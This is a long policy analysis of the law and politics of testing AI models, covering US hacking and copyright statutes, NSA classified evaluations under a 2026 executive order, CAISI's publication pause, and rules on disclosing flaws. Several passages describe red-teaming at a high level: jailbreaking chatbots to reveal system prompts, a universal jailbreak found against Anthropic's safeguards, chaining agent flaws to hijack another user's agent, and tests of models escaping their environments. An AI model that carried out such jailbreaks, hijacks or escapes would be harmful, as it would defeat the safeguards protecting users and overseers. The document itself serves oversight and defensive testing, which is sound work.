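In the round now under way, supporters of new exemptions have until December 7, 2026, to submit their first evidence, and any exemptions would run from October 2027, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs a full review, so the exemption for security research should continue. But that exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the system owner's permission, so it offers little to someone testing a closed model on the developer's servers without permission.

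Companies are also still trying to use section 1201 against automated access. Masnick (2026) reported on Techdirt that a judge had dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi, which automatically collects Google's search results, but had allowed Google to refile. A developer could try a similar claim against an evaluator whose software sends thousands of prompts.

### The same test by three people

Suppose an NSA analyst, an employee of an NSA contractor and a university researcher each buy a subscription to the same American chatbot. Each sends it 200 jailbreak prompts asking for code to attack an outdated web server the tester owns, and records the answers.

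| Tester | Hacking statute | Section 1201 | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA analyst | Low risk even without the exemption, which applies if the test is lawfully authorized | Low risk, with an exemption on the same condition | The click probably doesn't bind the agency, but the developer can close the account |
| Contractor's employee | Low risk, but the exemption doesn't mention contractors | Low risk, and the exemption names contractors | The contractor is probably bound by the terms |
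| University researcher | Low risk under *Van Buren*, with no exemption | Low risk on the Register's reading, with no exemption | The researcher, and perhaps the university, is bound by the terms |

The exemptions make little difference for this test, because all three people use valid logins and read only what the model generates for them. The researcher and the analyst both worry mainly about losing their accounts, since the analyst's exemptions don't oblige a developer to keep serving anyone.

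The exemptions matter more as the tests become more intrusive. If all three jailbreak the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, a court that agreed with the NTIA could find that the researcher violated section 1201, while the other two could rely on the exemption. If the developer bans all three and they open new accounts under other names, the researcher probably doesn't violate section 1201 but could violate the hacking statute under *Power Ventures*.

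Now suppose the researcher and the analyst each find a bug that exposes other customers' conversations and use it to download a thousand of them. The researcher has very likely committed a crime, since *Van Buren* does not protect people who access files that are off-limits to them. The Justice Department's policy might protect someone who opened one conversation to confirm the bug, but it is very unlikely to protect someone who downloaded a thousand. The analyst's download is legal under the hacking statute only if the NSA had lawful authority for it, which would be very hard to establish for bulk collection of Americans' private conversations.

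The contractor's position is the least certain. A contractor could argue that work done on the NSA's orders is an "activity of" the agency even if a private company's employee does it. But section 1201 mentions contractors and the hacking statute doesn't, which suggests that Congress mentions them when it means to include them. Prosecutors would be unlikely to charge a contractor for following lawful instructions, but the developer could sue. Government contractors can sometimes claim immunity for authorized work, and the government could try to keep secret evidence out of court.

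Working for a foreign government gives a company less protection. WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, for hacking users' phones. NSO argued that it shared its customers' immunity, but American courts rejected the argument, and in 2024 a judge found NSO liable under the hacking statute and for breaking WhatsApp's terms of service.

Almost none of this applies to open-weight models. A researcher who downloads GLM-5.2 and jailbreaks it on a university computer doesn't access anyone else's system. The Register cited evidence that independent testing had concentrated on Meta's downloadable models for this reason. The law therefore gives researchers another reason to choose open-weight models, in addition to the technical advantages of having the weights.

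### What still limits an intelligence agency

The NSA's two main missions are collecting foreign signals intelligence and protecting national security systems, the computers that handle classified and military information. The first mission could probably justify examining a Chinese model, and the second could probably justify testing an American model before the Pentagon installs it, but neither would justify testing whether a chatbot helps teenagers cheat on their homework.

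Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents amended, sets the basic rules for US intelligence agencies. Within the United States, they must collect information by the least intrusive methods feasible. They may collect, keep and share information about "US persons" only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. US persons include citizens, permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the country, so information about OpenAI or Anthropic can fall under the same rules as information about an individual American.

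The Defense Department's version of these procedures, Manual 5240.01 from 2016, applies to the NSA. It allows the collection of publicly available information for an authorized purpose, and it defines such information to include material that anyone can get by subscription or purchase. Answers from an ordinary paid chatbot account probably qualify. It is less clear whether answers obtained through a jailbreak do, because any subscriber could type the same prompt but the developer doesn't mean to offer those answers to anyone.

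The answers may also contain personal information, such as a real engineer's name and phone number in a plan for a phishing attack. An analyst must then decide whether the agency has a reason to keep these details. The manual gives agencies up to five years to decide this for information about Americans that they collected intentionally, and it limits whom they may share it with. Agencies also may not collect information about Americans solely to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects, so an NSA study of the political slant of American chatbots, similar to what Estonia's service did with DeepSeek, would be much harder to justify than a test of their hacking ability.

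Outsiders can rarely see whether an agency respects these limits. Inspectors general and congressional committees oversee the work largely in secret. The developer may never learn that a test took place, so it has little opportunity to challenge the agency's authority.

Secrecy law also restricts what agency testers can do with their findings. If the NSA classifies a result, an analyst who gives it to a journalist or to an uncleared employee of the developer can go to prison. On most subjects, a university researcher who reaches the same result can publish it immediately, despite having fewer legal protections for doing the test.

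### Why a model's answer can be a nuclear secret

Information usually becomes classified when an authorized official decides that releasing it would harm national security, and the government must own, produce or control it. Information about nuclear weapons is an exception. The Atomic Energy Act defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on the production of the material they need, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because it is classified without an official having to decide that it should be.

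The definition of restricted data doesn't depend on who or what produced the data. If a model combined details from physics papers into a workable design for a weapon component, its answer could be restricted data as soon as it appeared, even if nobody had put a secret into the model. The hacking statute also treats restricted data specially. Its first offense includes obtaining such data by breaking into a computer and passing it on with reason to believe that it could harm the United States (CustomsMobile, *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*).

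The government's power over privately created information is less settled. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that the journalist Howard Morland had assembled from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional. Energy Department regulations have also allowed only the department's top two officials to classify privately generated nuclear data. A researcher who gets a bomb design out of a chatbot is therefore in an uncertain legal position and would be unwise to publish it.

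A government evaluator's grades can be as sensitive as the model's answers. Thousands of web pages describe how a nuclear weapon might work, many of them wrongly. If a cleared expert marks 20 model answers as right or wrong, the marks show which public claims are true. The questions can also reveal secrets, because an expert would ask about the steps that matter most.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Its experts tested the model in a top-secret environment to find out whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic cooperated by supplying the model, but it could not simply receive the full results and train on them, because most of its staff lacked the clearance to read them.

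To get around this, the NNSA withheld the dangerous details and gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The list was at a classification level that the company's engineers could use. Anthropic built a filter from it and reported in August 2025 that the filter had classified conversations with 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests. The company then began running the filter on Claude's traffic. Outsiders can't check how well the list matches the real dangers without access to the secrets behind it. A university could test whether the filter blocks harmless questions about reactors, but it would have no safe way to find out which weapons questions get through.

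### Britain's warrants

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to access a program or data on a computer knowing that the access is unauthorized. The US statute gives intelligence agencies a general exemption, but the British act instead allows for conduct that other laws authorize, so GCHQ often needs a warrant.

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence service generally needs an "equipment interference" warrant before obtaining communications or private information in a way that would otherwise be a computer misuse offense connected to the British Isles. A minister issues the warrant, and an independent judicial commissioner must normally approve it. A separate 1994 law lets ministers authorize some acts abroad. GCHQ would have to justify exploiting a bug in a chatbot company's London servers to someone outside the agency in advance. The American hacking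 statute requires no approval for an NSA analyst relying on its exemption, though the analyst may need other approvals.

UK AISI has no power to request warrants and depends on the same kinds of access as a university. British researchers are in a weaker position than American ones in one respect, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 contains no defense for good-faith security research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on one.

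### The EU's power to demand access

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether by a public agency or a private company. The act also does not affect member states' responsibility for national security. It still covers a commercial chatbot that an army buys, because other customers use the chatbot too.

This exclusion differs from the American exemptions because it frees Estonia's intelligence service from the AI Act's rules on such systems but doesn't permit the service to break into a developer's computers, which is a matter for Estonian law. A 2013 EU directive requires every member state to criminalize serious cases of intentional access that breach a security measure. According to the directive's preamble, breaking terms of service alone should not create criminal liability, which is a clearer answer than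 the US Supreme Court gave in *Van Buren*. Portugal went further in 2025 and exempted some good-faith security research from punishment.

The act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it, a power that the NSA's exemptions don't include. The office can do this to check whether a developer is following the rules, when the developer's documents aren't enough to tell, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts, and the access can be through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

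A developer can close an American analyst's account in the middle of a test, even if the analyst has every legal exemption, but it would risk a fine if it cut off the EU's AI Office. However, a formal demand from the AI Office warns the developer of the test. The AI Office also has less power over a Chinese company with no offices or revenue in Europe, which might ignore the fine. If that company has published its weights, the AI Office can download them like anyone else.

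## The NSA's classified tests of American models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invites American developers to let the government test their strongest models for hacking ability before release. No US agency has the EU AI Office's power to demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. The tests are classified and the government has not published its rules for them, so most accounts of how the process works come from anonymous sources in news reports.

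### The process in section 3

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, gave the agencies 60 days to set up the process. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, share the work.

Their first task is to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The wording does not make fully clear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model, but Defense One interprets it as including rulings on individual models.

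Secrecy has technical advantages. Publishing a benchmark built on real, unpatched flaws would help attackers, and developers who don't know the threshold can't adjust a model to score just below it. But they also can't predict whether their next model will qualify. The order partly addresses this by letting developers ask about models still under development and by having agencies share their assessments "as appropriate."

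A developer with a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners," such as banks or power companies that would use it to find their own weaknesses. The 30 days are counted back from this early release, which may come well before the public one. If a developer planned to give a model to banks on October 1 and to everyone on November 1, the government's 30 days would start on September 1. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply with the order. The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together.

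The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but doesn't spell them out. Limits on use matter especially with the NSA, because an unreleased model that is good at finding flaws would be valuable to an agency that breaks into foreign networks. Nondisclosure terms protect trade secrets, but they can also prevent testers from publishing a bad result.

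Nothing in section 3 of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that felt forced to submit a model couldn't sue under the no-licensing clause. The order doesn't provide any appeal against the director's decision either.

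### The civilian agreements that came first

CAISI already had agreements with five American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with its predecessor in 2024 and renegotiated before the other three joined in May 2026. CAISI counts more than 40 evaluations, often with safeguards reduced, without separating quick checks of one ability from weeks of red-teaming. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

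The agreements also allow classified testing. NIST announced that evaluators from across the government may take part, and that they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, CAISI's interagency group of experts. The NSA belonged to the taskforce when the Commerce Department created it in 2024, so it may have helped test unreleased American models well before the order.

The order added a secret threshold for hacking ability and put an intelligence official in charge of it. It also gave the government a say in who gets a model early. The resulting division of labor is complicated:

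| Task | Who leads |
|---|---|
| Unclassified evaluations and routine contact with developers | CAISI |
| Designing the classified hacking benchmark | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA |
| Deciding what counts as a covered frontier model | The NSA's director |
| Reviewing the models that developers submit | Officials from several agencies, according to unnamed sources |
| Choosing trusted partners | The developer and the government together |
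| Export controls on models | The Commerce Department |
| Coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies | The Super Intelligence Force |

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. Its leader, Jay Clayton, oversees the NSA and other agencies as director of national intelligence. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA has no visible part in the force. The June order nonetheless requires the NSA's director to consult CISA about covered models. The force's job also overlaps with that of CAISI, which the commerce secretary had made the industry's main contact for testing, so a developer with an unreleased model could reasonably be unsure which body to contact.

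NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of June 5, gives the NSA a further reason to want early access. It directs the security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. It also directs the NSA's AI Security Center to work with industry on protecting AI technology, work that the Congressional Research Service says could include joint testing. The NSA may therefore want both to delay the public release of a model that is very good at hacking and to use the model itself.

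### The unpublished framework

On August 4, White House staff went over the newly finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies. Those present agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said the details would go only to participating companies. That left allied governments unsure whether they could qualify as trusted partners.

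People briefed on the meetings described some of the framework's contents in another article that day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In their account, a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees would have limited access to it.

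Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the results more relevant to the product customers will get, but leaves less time to fix problems. It also misses the period when only the developer is using the model, which can be dangerous too. According to Nolan, an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the break-in at Hugging Face.

Excluding open-weight models makes little difference for Chinese ones, because Moonshot and DeepSeek were never likely to give the NSA a month's early access, and US agencies can download their models after release. The exclusion is harder to defend for American open-weight models. The government can ask a developer to withdraw a closed model if a problem turns up, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more useful for an open-weight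 model than for a closed one with the same hacking ability.

Nolan reported that some developers of open-weight models are unhappy about being exempt because they fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, wants access to "all the models," which is more than the framework offers. But he was talking about obtaining and using models as well as testing them. He also said people at the agency would double- and triple-check that its use of the models complied with the law.

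### The reported cost

In September 2026 the Washington Sun reported that testing AI models was costing billions of dollars that year. Outsiders can't check this against the NSA's budget, which is classified. The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the benchmarking would need.

Billions of dollars would be an extraordinary sum for evaluations alone, hundreds of times CAISI's annual budget. A full run of UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, so a billion dollars would pay for nearly 12 million runs. If the figure is right, most of the money is probably going to chips, secure data centers and staff, some of which would also support the agencies' everyday use of AI.

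A separate request fits that explanation. The White House approved a secret plan to spend $9 billion on advanced chips so that the spy agencies could make full use of the latest models, according to current and former officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). Not all of that spending should be counted as testing, and it isn't clear whether the Washington Sun's figure includes any of it.

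### How voluntary the process is

The government made its strongest intervention so far without relying on the order. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licensing requirement on one company without a general rule. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving its Mythos or Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

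Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone that night (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026), presumably because it couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones. The department withdrew the requirement on June 30, after the government had worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

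Anthropic already had a CAISI agreement, so cooperating with government testers had not protected it. Its legal options were also limited because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

OpenAI's experience was milder. On June 25 an unnamed source said that two White House offices had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The next day OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary but also wrote that it was acting at the government's request.

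Accounts differ on the government's part in choosing those companies. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about their participation, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved it. In July, a source told Axios for another *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a wide launch after more testing. OpenAI released the model on July 9.

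OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request. But it had just seen the government impose export controls on the models of its competitor Anthropic, and those controls were still in force when the request came. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the Anthropic episode affects companies' compliance with the order.

Meta's case is some evidence that a company could refuse, or at least delay. On June 24 the White House publicly called on Meta to submit its models for review and said it hoped for an agreement soon (Hale 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). There is no public record of Meta being penalized for holding out until then, and it attended the August meeting.

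"Voluntary" therefore describes the order accurately but is misleading about the position of a developer with a leading closed model. No such developer is publicly known to have refused outright, so the consequences of refusing remain untested.

### The report of rejected models

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published on December 6, 2026, Axios co-founder Jim VandeHei claims that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He also claims that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models," and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime."

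The claim is important but has little support. VandeHei gives no source for it, not even an anonymous one, and doesn't name the models or explain what it means to reject one. As of December 7, neither the NSA nor any developer appeared to have publicly confirmed or denied the claim.

Known events could explain part of the claim. The government got two Anthropic models taken off the market in June and delayed GPT-5.6, which OpenAI sells in three versions. Someone who counted all five could truthfully say, without knowing of any secret case, that the administration had pulled back several models. The word "rejected" is harder to explain this way, because the government eventually allowed all five to be released.

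The public evidence about GPT-5.6 also points to agencies other than the NSA. White House offices made the request and CAISI did the testing. The reported link to the intelligence agencies is that the administration thought a staggered launch would give them time to identify threats, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), citing The Information.

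Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their AI work on code-breaking at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). If the NSA can stop a line of research by asking, it could probably also delay a model's release, but the story doesn't show that it has rejected a model.

### Whether testing by consent can be independent

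An evaluator that needs a developer's consent can still judge independently. The NSA's director sets the threshold without the developer's approval, the NSA takes no money from developers for the tests, and developers can't change the results. In these respects, the NSA is more independent than most private evaluators, whose contracts developers can decline to renew.

The weak point of these tests is that the order lets the developer decide whether to offer a model and which version to supply. Suppose a developer supplies a version that solves 40 percent of the benchmark's tasks, then improves its coding ability in the last week before launch so that the released version solves 55 percent. The NSA's result, though accurate for the version it tested, would understate the released model's score by 15 percentage points.

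The agency could check for this by buying an ordinary subscription after launch and repeating some of the tests. This wouldn't require the developer's cooperation, and it would be useful even though the public version's filters would hide some of the model's ability. There is no public evidence that the NSA does this with American models. If it doesn't, its tests of a new closed model depend on access the developer chose to give.

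A developer is less likely to withhold a model if it fears the government will retaliate with export controls, so the need for its consent is less of a limit on testing. But the White House and the Commerce Department control that pressure more than the testers do, and could also use it to influence how officials treat a result. Being independent of the developer therefore doesn't make the NSA fully independent, since its director serves under the president and its staff might want to use the model they are testing.

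### The case for the NSA

VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the technical skill and staff to red-team the best models and handle an encryption crisis, and considers its involvement smart and proactive. The agency employs professional hackers, so it can judge whether a model's attack would work against a defended network. UK AISI's main range has no defenders. The NSA also tracks foreign governments' hackers and could build tasks around their methods, which a civilian evaluator might not know about or be allowed to describe.

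The NSA's secure buildings are another advantage because they help protect an unreleased model's weights. Anyone who stole the weights would get the model's hacking ability without its filters. The NSA is also vulnerable to theft, though. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the agency, and attackers soon used one of them in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

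Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to make the decisions about AI research on code-breaking, which he called a special case.

VandeHei's claim that no other agency could do the job goes too far. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 before its wide release, and UK AISI, a civilian institute, has built simulated networks that the strongest models still struggle with. The NSA probably has the best hackers in the US government, but that is a better reason for it to write and run the hardest tests than to decide which models count.

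### The case against

Most critics object to the secrecy. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to put frontier AI oversight under civilian leadership, argues that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned." Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that rules meant to protect the public don't work if only the companies know them.

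Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the process a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. He fears that companies are already under too much control, whereas Trahan and McGuire want rules that bind companies more clearly. All three could support publishing the framework, but they would disagree about its contents.

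Another objection, made by Mingyan Liu in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. Even a careful evaluator can make errors. Suppose a benchmark had 41 all-or-nothing tasks, the number in ExploitBench, and a threshold of 21 successes. If each task were an independent trial, a model with a true success rate of 45 percent would reach the threshold by luck about one time in four. A developer that suspected such an error couldn't inspect the tasks, and the order gives it no right to a second test.

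Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and don't need developers' money, but they depend on government contracts, many of them with the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department. They would therefore be much better placed to catch a technical error than to resist political pressure. Their review would also use part of an already short 30-day window. Liu separately wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would make it easier for a company left out of a preview like GPT-5.6's to challenge the decision.

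Another weakness is that the benchmark covers only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model under the order, even if it could help design a pathogen. CAISI does test for biological and chemical dangers, but those tests don't trigger the order's 30-day offer. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to set federal safety standards and require independent testing, including for models' ability to escape their test environments, according to Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. The NSA would be well suited to testing for such escapes, which often depend on hacking skill, but its expertise would help much less in judging whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work.

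## The June 2026 order to stop publishing US evaluations

On June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. The pause was to last while agencies put the executive order into effect. Because the NSA's new tests were going to be secret, the pause threatened the main public source of the US government's findings about AI models.

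### What officials told CAISI

The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and no written instruction has become public. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's article. The reported reason was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston answered the Journal in general terms, calling the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort."

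If the pause was meant to allow time to put the order into effect, it should have ended in August, when the White House finished its testing framework. Concern about misuse could justify a pause of any length, because models will probably keep getting better at hacking.

Rivalry between offices may also have played a part. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Cairncross may already have had some control over CAISI, which would help explain how a White House official could give instructions to a Commerce Department office. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had six months earlier invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to co-manage the center.

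The center also had no settled leader to argue for publication. *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that its director, Chris Fall, resigned without public explanation in July, after three months in the job. ABC News reported that the administration had fired Fall's predecessor within days of hiring him.

### Senator Budd's letter and other objections

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the order in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios dated June 26, which he made public on June 30 (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd (2026) argues that open findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek's security flaws helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supports the NSA's role and wants it to work with CAISI. He asked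 the officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible," which leaves room to keep some findings secret.

His best example concerns Chinese models, so an official could accept it and still keep every finding about American models private. The argument about helping researchers applies to both Chinese and American models. An American hospital choosing a chatbot would benefit at least as much from a government report on the American products it is likely to buy as from one on Chinese products.

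OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI shortly before the news broke. ABC News reported that Congress started asking in August why the reports had stopped, though Budd had already asked in June. ABC News also compared AI testing with car safety, where the government crash-tests cars and publishes the results. The comparison is fair for products already on sale but weaker for unreleased models, because their test results could help someone cause harm in a way that crash ratings don't.

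### What CAISI published afterwards

CAISI published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on July 8, eight days after Budd released his letter. Its joint report with UK AISI on Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on July 23. NIST also lists a later item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14, and guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. The newest item, open for public comment until February 22, 2027, is a draft on measuring uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

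ABC News therefore spoke too broadly in November when it said the center had stopped publishing its research. But NIST's list contains no report devoted to an American model after June 9. For example, CAISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before the model's wide release in July but has published no report on it.

Public reports on American models were already rare before the halt. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and UK AISI published their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The full model evaluations that CAISI published in 2025 and the first half of 2026 were of Chinese models and used American ones for comparison. The halt may therefore have prevented new reports on American models, but it didn't end a regular series of them.

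Some American results still appeared during the halt. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gave scores for named American models, including Mythos Preview, an early version of the model that had reportedly worried officials a month before. Two weeks later, the joint report on Kimi K3 gave only combined results for unnamed American models. Officials may have tightened the rules between the two reports, or the later report may have covered American models whose developers wanted confidentiality.

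The GLM-5.2 report came out before the White House had finished its framework, so the pause had not expired. Officials probably made an exception for Chinese open-weight models, either from the start or after complaints. Publishing evaluations of these models breaks no promise to a developer, and the framework does not cover them.

### Who may learn of a finding

An agency that finds a problem in a model has to decide whom to tell, and the rules depend on the audience.

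| Audience | Main rule | What the audience usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Coordinated disclosure, or the terms of a testing agreement | Enough detail to fix the problem |
| Other US agencies | Classification rules, if the finding is secret | Full results, for staff with a clearance and a need to know |
| Allied governments | Intelligence-sharing arrangements | What the agency that made the finding agrees to release |
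| The public | The agency's choice to publish, within secrecy law and any agreement with the developer | Scores and methods, a general warning, or nothing |

Under President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526, officials may classify information only if releasing it could reasonably be expected to damage national security. They may not classify it to hide a mistake or prevent embarrassment. These limits seem not to have applied to the halt at CAISI, since there is no public evidence that anyone classified the center's results. An official who tells staff not to publish unclassified work doesn't have to identify any damage from publication.

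Outsiders can request unclassified records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act protects trade secrets, and requests can take a long time. Even a lawsuit may not produce the records. Cairncross's office withheld key documents about the testing framework from the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project despite a settlement with the group, according to The Information.

Allies face a further restriction. The agency that produces intelligence normally decides which countries may see it, and a country that receives it may not pass it on without permission. If the NSA found a serious flaw in an American model, it could tell GCHQ under the long-standing US-UK agreement. Taiwan is outside that agreement and would have to wait for the US government to decide whether to share the finding. By contrast, Taiwanese officials can read CAISI's GLM-5.2 report as soon as anyone else can.

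### The flaws reported privately in 2025

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way to tell a developer about a flaw. The finder reports it privately, gives the developer time to fix it, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, a developer could leave a flaw in place for years without users ever knowing.

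CAISI and UK AISI followed the first half of this procedure with OpenAI and Anthropic. The developers described the work in September 2025, and CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported the details. OpenAI's work with CAISI uncovered two new flaws in an AI agent that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

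OpenAI's engineers first thought the flaws were useless because other protections stood in the way. The outside researchers then combined them with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. The researchers did more than add labor, because they found a danger that OpenAI had seen and dismissed.

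UK AISI worked on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse from May to August. OpenAI gave it unreleased safeguards, models without guardrails, and access to internal monitoring models. At Anthropic, the government testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many kinds of forbidden request. Anthropic judged the flaw too serious for a patch and restructured its safeguards instead. Anthropic concluded that deeper access helps government testers find more sophisticated flaws.

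A fix is harder to confirm in a model than in ordinary software, where a programmer can correct the faulty line of code and test that the attack no longer works. A model trained to refuse one jailbreak may still accept a reworded version, so a tester needs to try many variants before anyone publishes the method. The same jailbreak may also work on competitors' models, which remain exposed if the tester tells only one developer. Academic researchers have therefore proposed shared reporting systems.

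Waiting to publish is less useful for an open-weight model, because a fix doesn't reach the copies people have already downloaded. Publishing early at least warns those people.

The 2025 disclosures came mostly from the developers, who chose which flaws to describe, so readers can't tell from their posts how many others remained unfixed. Still, both companies admitted to serious failures when they could have kept quiet, and the agent flaws are described precisely enough for other developers to learn from them.

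### How the vulnerabilities equities process works

An intelligence agency may not want a flaw fixed. The NSA could use a flaw in an email program to read a foreign ministry's messages, while criminals could use the same flaw against an American hospital. The US government uses the vulnerabilities equities process to decide whether to report a flaw to the product's maker or keep it secret for intelligence, police or military use.

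The White House published the process's charter in November 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. The secretariat informs the other member agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to say whether they have an interest in it. The interested agencies try to agree on what should happen. A board then decides, by vote if necessary. The board includes the Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments as well as the intelligence agencies. An agency that disagrees with the decision can appeal through the National Security Council.

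The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to tell the maker within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision every year. It can also choose a middle option, such as telling allies in secret or giving users advice without describing the flaw. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had first reviewed in earlier years, but did not report how many it kept secret.

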